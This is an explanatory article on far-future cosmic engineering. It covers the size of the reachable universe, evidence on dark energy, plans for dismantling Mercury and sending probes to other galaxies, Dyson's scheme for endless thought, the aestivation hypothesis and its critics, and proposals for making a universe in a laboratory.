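# Cosmic engineering, ancestor simulation and vacuum decay in the far future after superintelligence

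## How large and how long-lived the reachable universe is

Cosmic engineering is the deliberate reshaping of matter, energy or spacetime on the scale of stars, galaxies or larger. Writers on the long-term future also discuss other things an advanced civilisation might do over millions to trillions of years, such as making new universes in a laboratory or running ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a civilisation's own past detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. They also worry about accidents on the same scale. The most drastic possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space would change into a different state, starting from a small bubble and spreading at nearly the speed of light. The subject draws on cosmology and quantum field theory to work out what is possible, and on moral philosophy to argue about what should be done. Almost all of it is theory,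 because nobody has built any of these things.

Many writers on this subject start from superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Because science and engineering consist largely of such tasks, these writers expect a superintelligence, if one arrives, to reach technological maturity (having nearly every capability that the laws of physics permit) much sooner than unaided humans would. If they are right, plans for other galaxies no longer concern only very remote descendants, and the limits of physics start to matter more than the limits of present engineering. They may be wrong, since some experiments take years however clever the experimenter is, but the physical limits are the same either way.

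### Why only part of the universe is within reach

The expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together, including our own Local Group, which has 55 members, but the gaps between groups keep growing. Cosmologists track this growth with the scale factor, a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. In their standard model, ΛCDM, the acceleration comes from dark energy (the Λ), whose density stays the same as space expands. The scale factor therefore approaches exponential growth, doubling about every 12 billion years (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021).

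It is not obvious why this should put galaxies out of reach for ever, given unlimited time to travel. The trick is to measure distance on a grid that expands along with space, so that each far-off galaxy keeps a nearly fixed position. Light crosses c/a(t) of this grid per unit of time, where c is the speed of light, and so it makes less headway as a(t) grows. Under purely exponential growth, a ray covers half as much of the grid in each doubling period as it did in the one before. Adding up ever-smaller halves gives a finite total:

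∫₀^∞ c·e^(−Ht) dt = c/H

Here H is the growth rate, ln 2 divided by 12 billion years, which gives a total of about 17.3 billion light years. Today's expansion is not yet purely exponential because matter still affects it. Ord includes matter in the calculation and gets 16.5 billion light years.

The reachable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Ord calls it the "affectable universe". Its boundary is the cosmic event horizon, which cosmologists usually define as the distance beyond which events happening now will never become visible from here. Both definitions describe the same sphere.

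We can see much more of the universe than we could ever reach. Light that set out at the Big Bang can cover a total of 62.9 billion light years in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space. It has already covered 46.4 billion, the radius of the observable universe, so anything leaving now can cover at most the remaining 16.5 billion. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe lie within that distance. Some of them are reachable even though they recede faster than light. Recession passes light speed at about 14.4 billion light years, which is inside the event horizon, and light leaving Earth today will eventually reach some of the galaxies beyond that line. People often assume otherwise and so underestimate the size of the reachable region.

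Ord estimates that the reachable universe holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. Its radius shrinks by about one light year each year in comoving coordinates, so it loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume, or three galaxies, per year. Losing 1% takes about 50 million years, so the loss from delay is vast in absolute terms but tiny as a proportion. After about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable.

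These figures are upper limits because they assume travel at the speed of light. A fleet that averages a fraction f of light speed can reach only f times as far, so the volume it can reach is proportional to f³. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach about a thousandth of the matter, or some 20 million galaxies.

### If dark energy is not constant

*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the study of the universe's far future, calls whether the universe will expand for ever or recollapse a "basic dilemma" for the field. The distances above all depend on dark energy being constant, which implies endless expansion.

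The future of the reachable universe depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Dark energy of constant density has w = −1. Ord finds that if w is instead constant at a value between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the reachable region is still finite. If w is above −1/3, travellers could keep reaching new galaxies without limit, although most of the matter may have decayed before they arrived. If w is below −1, expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms within a finite time, in a "Big Rip".

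Evidence that w changes has come mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that DESI researchers found evidence for varying dark energy at 3 to 4 standard deviations when they combined their map with supernovae and the background radiation left over from the early universe. In the fitted model, w rises from −1.7 in the distant past towards large positive values in the future, which would take it past −1/3 and end the acceleration. But the model is a simple formula fitted to past expansion, so extending it trillions of years ahead is very speculative. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more physical model and finds a 93.8% preference for a future transition that could end in cosmic collapse. That percentage applies only within that model, so it is not the probability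 that our universe will collapse.

Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take the evidence that dark energy is changing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh as "very convinced" by the DESI result, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026) reports that a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, combined its six years of observations with other data and got w = −0.981, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. This is close to the −1 expected if dark energy is constant, but the fit assumes that w has never changed, so values below −1 in the past and above −1 more recently could average out. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) adds that a more precise DESI result in July 2026 moved part of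 the evidence back towards the standard model. But in November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described the Dark Energy Survey's final results as not quite fitting that model. The limit of 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy stays constant, which is still the simplest assumption and a reasonable default.

### The stages of cosmic time

The astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin set out the standard timetable for the far future in *A Dying Universe* (1997). They count time in powers of ten because the processes involved differ so much in speed. Their eras, excluding the radiation-dominated period just after the Big Bang, are as follows.

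| Era | Years after the Big Bang | Main contents or events |
|---|---|---|
| Stelliferous | 10⁶ to 10¹⁴ | Ordinary stars form and shine |
| Degenerate | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁷ | Dead and failed stars hold most ordinary matter; protons decay |
| Black Hole | 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Black holes slowly evaporate |
| Dark | after 10¹⁰⁰ | Thin radiation, neutrinos, electrons and positrons remain |

The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, and the smallest stars burn for around 10¹³ years, so the age of stars has barely begun. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80% of all the stars ever formed have yet to evolve significantly. By about 10¹⁹ years, close encounters between stars will have thrown most of them out of the galaxy, leaving perhaps 1 to 10% of its mass in the central black hole.

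The later rows are much less certain than the first. They assume that protons decay, which has never been observed. If protons last longer than assumed, dead stars could outlast many of the black holes. Adams and Laughlin also wrote before the accelerating expansion of the universe was discovered in 1998, and they treated the energy of empty space as an unknown. They noted that even a very small amount would eventually carry distant objects out of contact with each other.

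The universe will break up into isolated groups of galaxies early in the Stelliferous Era. After about 1.5 × 10¹¹ years, when less than 0.2% of the era has passed, every galaxy outside the Local Group will be beyond our event horizon. By Ord's figures, travellers leaving now at light speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, so they would find stars still burning almost everywhere. A civilisation that did this would spend far longer living in those galaxies than travelling to them.

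### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A civilisation with that much time on its hands would still have a finite supply of energy. How much thinking or simulating it could buy depends partly on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means taking a memory that might hold either 0 or 1 and forcing it into one known state. This halves the number of possible states and lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T, the minimum is therefore

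E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 K, close to the 2.7 K of the cosmic background radiation today. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 K and a hundred times as many at 3 K. The background cools as space expands, so a civilisation that waited could erase more bits per joule. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept its steps reversible could in principle do more with the same energy.

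### False vacuums and causal engineering

In quantum field theory, a vacuum is a state of fields, which are quantities with a value at every point in space. Particles are disturbances in those fields. In a vacuum, each field rests at a value where any small change would raise its energy, like a ball at the bottom of a valley, but there may be a deeper valley elsewhere. A simple case of the example that Adams and Laughlin use is a field Φ with energy density V(Φ) = λΦ⁴ − aΦ³ + bΦ², where all three constants are positive. This always has a valley at Φ = 0, where V is zero. If a² is greater than 4λb, there is a second, deeper valley where V is negative. A field at zero is then in a false vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances but is not the lowest-energy state. The deeper valley is the true vacuum. Nobody knows whether the vacuum we live in is false. A false vacuum is metastable,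 meaning that it can last a very long time but still decay by quantum tunnelling through the barrier between the valleys.

Causal engineering, as one might call it, means deliberately changing which events can affect which, and it can involve both horizons and vacuums. The phrase has no settled use in the literature, but it covers several seemingly unrelated proposals, including new universes and time loops. Moving things far enough through space would also count, since two galaxies that a civilisation brought together before the horizon closed could go on affecting each other for ever. Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that constant dark energy rules out eternal life for any civilisation, but they allow that strong gravity might change the geometry or topology of space enough to let life or information cross apparent causal boundaries. One route might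 be a baby universe, a region of space that expands on its own and loses contact with the space it came from. They offer this as a hope and give no design for doing it.

### What is at stake

An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a lesser disaster from which humanity cannot recover. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do now. Longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

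Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, distinguishes the number of people who could exist from the expected number, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a deliberately conservative estimate, assumed a billion lives per century around each star. At that rate, 10²¹ stars, the low end of Ord's range, would support 10³⁰ lives per century. If the chance of ever settling those stars were one in a million, the expected number would be 10²⁴ per century, still more than a hundred trillion times the number of people alive today.

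## Settling galaxies, gathering matter and waiting for a colder universe

Estimates of how many lives the future might hold are based on stars that someone would first have to reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could reach them with known physics. They concluded that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch a probe to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task they can perform. The first assumption allows for machines that copy themselves, since bacteria and oak trees already do. The second means that the size of a project would not be an obstacle, provided there is enough energy and some machines can build more machines.

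### Dismantling Mercury

The launches need far more power than a planet's surface could collect, so the plan begins with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kg per square metre. That is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, and mirrors could be much thinner.

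Overcoming Mercury's gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. Nobody could supply that much energy at the start, so the project has to build up its own power supply, beginning with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy and that a tenth of this energy goes into launching material into space. Turning the material into solar collectors and putting them in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors then beam their power back to Mercury, and the cycle repeats.

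Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so on these figures the first square kilometre of collectors could lift about 30 kg per second. Five years at that rate would supply enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. With growth this fast, the size of the first array hardly matters. By this calculation, the whole planet would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. The paper acknowledges that the hot core could be a problem. Even if each batch took fifteen years instead of five, the job would take only about a century.

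### Launching and stopping the probes

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and many other things from material it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator with a mass of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. They draw on the example of an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grow into an oak that produces more acorns. Since nobody knows how to build such a machine, they also repeat their calculations for a 500-tonne replicator, taken from a conservative 1980 design.

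A fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnets, launches the probes with at least 50% efficiency, so they need no fuel for departure. They fly straight to their target galaxies instead of travelling from star to star, because a longer trip through nearly empty space only takes more time. On arrival, a replicator builds its own swarm and sends smaller, slower probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

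Stopping is the hard part. The probe has to carry its own brakes, and for a rocket the relativistic rocket equation sets the price:

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c the speed of light, I the effective exhaust speed, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left afterwards. Because of the logarithm, the fuel needed rises exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. The table gives the resulting plans. Its times are based on a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and a launcher that wastes half of that power.

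| Brakes | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy (joules) | Time to power all launches | Same, with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
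| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row is possible because a coasting probe keeps reaching galaxies that recede from home faster than the ones before, so the expansion of space reduces its speed relative to its surroundings. With the right launch speed, it could drift into a distant galaxy almost at rest, though this would take an extremely long time. The same effect reduces the distance covered on every other trip. A probe launched at half the speed of light travels about 4 billion light years, roughly half as far as a ship that could hold that speed all the way.

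The paper identifies two of its inputs as fragile. One is the efficiency of the rockets. If the fission rocket had half the assumed exhaust speed, the ratio of initial to final mass (m₀/m₁) would be squared, and the probe's initial mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to 32 million tonnes.

The other is dust, because at 99% of light speed a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, so the plan sends 40 to each. With ten times as many grains, it would be around 10¹⁵. The paper says that this much dust would make anything beyond the Local Group "problematic". By its own formula, though, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough out to a tenth of the original distance,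 or 1.3 billion light years, which is well beyond the Local Group.

The conclusion holds even under much less favorable assumptions, because so much energy and time are available. Replacing the 30-gram replicator with one nearly 17 million times heavier raises the energy needed from six hours of the Sun's output to 11,400 years of it, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale. Reliability is a harder problem, because the probes must still work after billions of years in space. No machine has come close to that, and more energy would not solve it.

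If expansion is this easy, other civilizations could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us, yet we see no sign of any. This is the Fermi paradox, and their paper makes it worse by adding millions of galaxies to the usual one. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or settlers may be hard to notice. But the lack of any sign is also some evidence, though not very strong, that expansion is harder than it looks in theory.

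### Bringing stars home

Settlers in different groups of galaxies would eventually lose contact as space expanded between them. A civilisation that wanted to stay in contact would have to bring distant matter to itself. Hooper (2018) proposes in *Life Versus Dark Energy* that such a civilisation spread outwards, surround suitable stars with collectors and use the stars' light to propel them back towards the Local Group. Gravity would hold them there against the expansion.

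If all the light that a star emits in a time Δt became energy of motion, the star would reach a speed of

v = √(2LΔt/M)

where L is its luminosity and M its mass. The Sun would reach 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Heavier stars are much brighter for their mass and so accelerate faster, but they burn out early: a star of twice the Sun's mass lasts less than two billion years. The lightest stars last for trillions of years but are too dim to outrun the expansion. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun.

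Hooper finds that if speeds are capped at 10% of light speed, such stars could come from about 160 million light years away, and a few from as far as 210 million. With a cap of 1% of light speed, the distance falls to about 65 million light years. He estimates that in the faster case, the Local Group would have several thousand times more starlight 30 billion years from now than it would without intervention.

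That gain is best read as an upper limit. Hooper assumes that all the energy in a star's light goes into moving it and, in a footnote, leaves the method for the advanced civilisation to work out. The one simple method he considers, a giant mirror that sends the light off in a single direction, would get the Sun to only 0.007% of light speed in a billion years. Going faster requires ejecting matter as well. When two bodies push each other apart, the lighter one takes most of the energy, so if a star ejected a little of its gas, most of the energy would go into the gas. Hooper is right that conservation of energy and momentum permits much higher speeds than the mirror gives, but a star couldn't get close to full efficiency without ejecting much of its mass.

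*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives another estimate. It assumes rockets that turn matter into exhaust moving at the speed of light, the physical limit, and accounts for the time needed to reach the matter. A supercluster, a large grouping of galaxy clusters, could then end up with about 2,700 times its original mass, though more than nine-tenths of all the reachable mass would be lost in the process. If gas and dark matter cannot serve as fuel, the gain falls by a factor of about a hundred, to somewhere in the tens.

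Gathering also reaches much less of the universe than settling. The most distant stars in Hooper's scenario are 210 million light years away, whereas even the slowest of the intergalactic probes reach 4 billion, a volume some 7,000 times as large. Whether the smaller amount of matter is worth more depends on what the civilisation values. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if knowledge counts only when everybody can share it, matter beyond the horizon is worth little. But if the happiness of a galaxy's inhabitants is what counts, the galaxy is worth as much out of contact as in contact, and there is no reason to move its stars.

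### Dyson's plan for endless thought

However much matter a civilisation collects, it must decide how fast to use it. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) argued that it need never run out. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on any particular substance, so life could move from flesh into whatever suits a cold universe. He then proposed that if we copied a creature with all its internal energies and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences, only slower by that factor. Dyson found this scaling rule plausible because of how quantum mechanics pairs energy with time, but he said that no experiment could yet test it.

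Under this rule, the speed of thought is proportional to temperature T. A colder creature thinks more slowly and also uses less energy for each step, so the power it needs for thinking is proportional to T². The energy needed for a given thought is therefore proportional to T, and a civilisation can get more thought from the same energy supply by cooling down.

A creature can't make a finite store of energy last forever just by cooling, because it must also get rid of its waste heat. Dyson showed that as its temperature T falls, the heat it produces falls as T², but the most that a body with a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls faster, as T³. Below some temperature, it can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it. This sets a minimum power, so its energy eventually runs out.

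His way round this was hibernation. The creature thinks for only part of the time but goes on radiating while it sleeps. Suppose that the temperature and the fraction of time awake both fall as t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. The totals from now on are then

experience ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt and energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt

The first integral grows without limit if α is at most 1/2, while the second stays finite if α is greater than 1/3. Any value between the two gives endless experience on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8. A society as complex as present-day humanity would then need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules for all eternity, which the Sun gives off in a matter of hours. But experience grows only as the fourth root of time, so to double its total, the society would have to wait until the universe was sixteen times older.

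Dyson also worried about memory. A finite amount of matter can hold only a limited number of digital bits, and he thought immortality was hardly worth having if one had to forget one's origins to make room for new experience. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, the number of measurable digits in the angle grows with the logarithm of time, which allows endless but very slow learning.

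### Why accelerating expansion defeats it

Dyson was writing two decades before the discovery that expansion is accelerating, and in his universe the temperature of space falls towards zero. Krauss and Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that constant dark energy prevents this, because the cosmic horizon gives off very faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Cooling a radiator below that temperature would require a refrigerator, which would use more energy than the cooling could recover. The radiation can't serve as a source of power either. If the energy needed for a thought is proportional to temperature, every thought therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

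Even at the minimum temperature, Dyson's scaling implies that a society as complex as humanity would get nearly a trillion years of experience from a single joule. His formulas would probably fail long before the temperature fell that low. At that temperature, the typical wavelength of thermal radiation is several times the distance to the horizon, and no machine smaller than that wavelength could radiate in the way he assumed.

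Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that life must end in any universe that expands for ever. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy, and any clock built from a finite number of particles will eventually break with nobody awake to mend it. They also argued that a finite system has only finitely many states to compute with, so a civilisation could at best repeat the same thoughts for ever. These arguments are less decisive than the one about temperature. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a survey of such proposals, reports Dyson's view that his plan fails if the acceleration continues, but adds that he thought analog computers could rescue its core from the other objections.

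So the two sides agree about the universe we seem to live in. Uncertainty about dark energy could reopen the question, and *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* notes that the prospects for life depend crucially on dark energy. If it faded away without causing a collapse, the temperature floor would disappear too. Dyson's plan would then be a possibility again, and the disputes about clocks and memory would reopen.

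### Sleeping through the warm era

Even if the total is finite, timing could greatly affect it. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources and then do almost nothing for over a trillion years. They call this aestivation, after the biological term for dormancy during a hot summer. They offer it as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, suggesting that aliens exist but most are waiting for the universe to cool.

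The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. Reversible computing avoids most erasures, but a computer must still erase bits to correct errors and reuse memory. In about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will have cooled from today's 2.7 K to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the minimum set by the cosmological horizon. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, which is the ratio of the two temperatures. By this estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth, used then, would allow more computation than that of the observable universe used now.

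Anyone is unlikely to achieve the full 10³⁰-fold gain, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a machine the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of a single bit. The design the paper calls more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ K, because below that temperature quantum effects set the limit and further cooling stops helping. This is a gain of about 300 million-fold over running at today's 2.7 K. But the design takes almost 10⁴⁵ years to use up its fuel, and matter may not last that long. If protons decay after about 10³³ years, the machine has to work faster, and its own waste heat keeps it at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. The gain is then roughly 400,000-fold, which would still make a long wait worthwhile if the reasoning behind it were right.

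### Whether waiting pays

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the need to wait for a colder universe. Erasing a bit moves entropy out of the memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assume that the entropy must go into the background radiation, so their argument depends heavily on the radiation's temperature. But any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium can take the entropy instead, and today's universe is full of such matter.

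Take two lumps of matter, one hot and one cold. A heat engine running between them can power a machine that pumps entropy out of a computer's memory and into the colder lump. This can go on until the lumps are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the total entropy of the lumps at the start and S_max their total at the end, both in units of Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear anywhere. The energy also stays in the lumps, so it remains available for use when the universe is colder.

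The disagreement is about how many future erasures a civilisation gives up by erasing a bit now. If erasing a bit today means radiating heat into a 2.7 K sky, it uses energy that could have powered up to 10³⁰ erasures later. If the civilisation instead stores the entropy in matter it controls, someone will eventually have to remove it, but each stored bit takes only one later erasure to remove, so erasing a bit now reduces the final total by just one.

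Bennett and colleagues do find a case in which patience pays. Suppose that a civilisation has used up every difference within its matter, which has all settled at one temperature T_R. The only remaining contrast is with the sky, at temperature T. The number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the heat capacity of the matter and k is Boltzmann's constant. When the sky is very cold, N grows as 1/T, just as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. An impatient civilisation that kept exploiting each small drop in the sky's temperature would get almost nothing after its first round, so here it really should wait. But it gets to this point only after it has taken control of all the matter within reach and exhausted it. Before then it could even wall off a volume of background radiation with inert material and use that as one more place to put entropy.

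Bennett and colleagues have the better thermodynamic argument about whether to sleep. A computer has to get rid of entropy, but it can put that entropy into a rock as well as into the sky. The dispute does not seem to rest on a misreading, since Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of his argument was fair. However, they have not shown that a cold universe is useless. In their own model most of the erasures could still come very late, so a careful civilisation would keep working in the meantime while saving its energy and avoiding leaking heat into a warm sky. They warn that the model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation and the limits of insulation, and that the advantage of late erasure might disappear in a more realistic model.

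This greatly weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations. Uncontrolled stars and gas constantly waste their capacity to absorb entropy, so an ambitious civilisation has a reason to take control of them early, and that work would be hard to hide. In partial defence, Sandberg and colleagues note that a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could convert matter entirely into energy would lose little by letting the stars shine. But it would need to be very confident that it could do so, because nobody has yet found a practical way to do this with ordinary matter on a large scale.

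## Making a new universe in a laboratory

A civilisation has a finite supply of matter if dark energy stays constant, but a new universe would come with its own supply. Physicists began asking in the 1980s whether anyone could make one, because the theory of inflation had changed their estimate of what it would take. According to this theory, the early universe was briefly in a false vacuum, which made it grow exponentially, and nearly all its matter appeared when that vacuum decayed. Alan Guth, who devised the first version of the theory, compares the mass needed with and without inflation in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* (1991). Without inflation, the universe had to contain, one second after the Big Bang, about ten billion times the mass of everything now visible, whereas about 10 kg is enough to start one with inflation.

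### Why so little would be enough

A false vacuum, unlike a gas, keeps the same density as it expands. Guth imagines a chamber full of false vacuum with a piston at one end. Pulling the piston out adds a volume ΔV of false vacuum, with energy ρc²ΔV, where ρ is its mass density. Whoever pulls the piston has to supply that energy, so the false vacuum must be pulling back, which means it has a negative pressure, p = −ρc².

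In general relativity, gravity slows the expansion of space at a rate proportional to ρ + 3p/c². For a false vacuum this equals −2ρ, so gravity speeds the expansion up instead. Space then grows exponentially at a rate χ, where χ² = 8πGρ/3. A region with a radius larger than about c/χ goes on inflating whatever happens outside it. The mass of false vacuum in a sphere of that radius is

M = (4π/3)ρ(c/χ)³ = c³/(2Gχ)

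Guth's figure of 10 kg, in a region about 10⁻²⁴ cm across, assumes a vacuum energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV. That scale is typical of theories that unify the forces of particle physics, and is several billion times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A denser vacuum has a larger χ and so needs less mass. *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* (Linde, 1992) estimates the seed's mass at about 100 kg for the same kind of theory, but at only a few hundred-thousandths of a gram if inflation starts near the Planck density, where known physics breaks down.

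The difficulty is that Guth's seed has a density of about 10⁷⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, and he doesn't claim that anyone has a way to produce it. Supplying the rest of the new universe's energy is less of a problem, because gravitational energy is negative and, in a closed universe, exactly cancels the energy of the matter.

### Where the new universe would go

Someone inside a large enough bubble of false vacuum would see it inflate. But someone outside would see a region of negative pressure surrounded by ordinary space at zero pressure, and would expect the bubble to shrink, which seems to contradict what the observer inside sees.

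Guth and two colleagues found that both observers are right, because the bubble bends space so strongly. If ordinary space were a flat rubber sheet, the bubble would be like a balloon swelling from it, joined by a narrow neck. The bubble makes new space as it grows, without taking any from the space outside. The neck then pinches off, and the bubble becomes a separate closed universe, which Guth calls a child universe. From outside, the whole event looks like a black hole forming.

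The laboratory's surroundings would be safe. *Stability, Singularities and Mass Thresholds in Child Universe Production* (2007) explains that the false vacuum has more energy than the space around it, so the force on the bubble's wall points away from the parent universe, which gains at most a black hole. In vacuum decay, by contrast, the lower-energy state is inside the bubble.

### Why it needs a singularity to start

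The bubble's radius changes like the position of a ball rolling up a hill, with the bubble's mass setting the ball's energy. A light bubble that starts small grows for a while and then collapses, as a ball with too little energy stops partway up and rolls back. Above a critical mass, the 10 kg of the earlier estimate, the ball gets over the top and the bubble grows for ever. But according to the equations, this second kind of bubble has to begin at a singularity, where density and curvature become infinite, and we have no initial singularity to start from.

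Farhi and Guth (1987) showed in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that forms in otherwise empty space and grows beyond a critical size must have emerged from an initial singularity. Better engineering would not remove this requirement. They relied on a theorem by Roger Penrose that is better known in its time-reversed form: matter that collapses fast enough must end in a singularity. An inflating bubble expands so fast that, run backwards, it is a collapse of this kind.

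The proof assumes the null energy condition, which for a fluid means that ρc² + p is never negative. Almost all classical theories of matter satisfy this condition, as does a false vacuum, for which the sum is exactly zero. Farhi and Guth called the result "an insurmountable obstacle", though they could not rule out an exception for bubbles that are not spherical. Guth later wrote that this possible exception probably reflected the limits of their proof rather than a real way around the obstacle.

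### The tunnelling route and its critics

Penrose's theorem is classical, so quantum mechanics might get round it. *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (Farhi, Guth and Guven, 1990) proposed starting with a bubble below the critical mass, which needs no singularity. Classically, the bubble would reach a maximum size and collapse. But a quantum particle can sometimes pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, and the bubble might likewise tunnel to a much larger radius with the same mass and then grow for ever.

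The usual way to calculate the probability is to find a smooth geometry, in imaginary time, that joins the small bubble to the large one, but they found that no proper geometry of this kind exists. They instead defined a looser object, a "pseudomanifold", in which volume can change sign, and conjectured that it gives the right probability. Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski got the same answer in 1990 by a different method that showed no such inconsistency. This agreement supports the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about real bubbles because both teams treated the wall as infinitely thin.

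Even if the answer is right, the probability of tunnelling is exponentially small. Guth considered it effectively zero for any laboratory at an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV. The probability rises as the vacuum gets denser, and he thought the process might be possible close to the Planck scale.

Some critics doubt that the bubble would ever reach the point of tunnelling. Linde pointed out that the only known way to make the small bubble is to heat a region until it changes phase. In realistic models the hot particles would then hold far more energy than the false vacuum, so the bubble would behave quite differently from the empty ones in the calculation. He also knew of no standard version of the inflation theories favoured at the time in which the wall would be thin. According to *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* (2005), small irregularities grow as the bubble expands, so a bubble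 that starts small enough loses its spherical shape before it could tunnel. Nobody knows whether a misshapen bubble can tunnel.

There is also an objection from entropy. Susskind (2021), in *Three Impossible Theories*, imagines that Bob surrounds the sleeping Alice with a shell of matter that collapses into a black hole, and that she wakes up in a small inflating universe. Her old surroundings, out to the cosmic horizon, had an entropy S_A of about 10¹²⁰. Her new ones have a much smaller entropy, S_B. The second law of thermodynamics allows such a drop only with a probability of about

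P ≈ e^(−(S_A − S_B))

The tunnelling calculation gives a probability that doesn't depend on S_A, so Susskind concludes that this probability is too large by a factor of roughly e^(S_A). He assumes that the region inside a cosmic horizon behaves as an isolated quantum system with finite entropy. He calls this assumption a conjecture and is less sure of it when the region falls into a black hole.

*Inflation in AdS/CFT* (2005) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that the new universe would turn a pure quantum state, which fully specifies a system, into a mixed one, and this never happens in an isolated quantum system. But the argument applies to anti-de Sitter space, which has negative vacuum energy, while our universe's vacuum energy appears to be positive.

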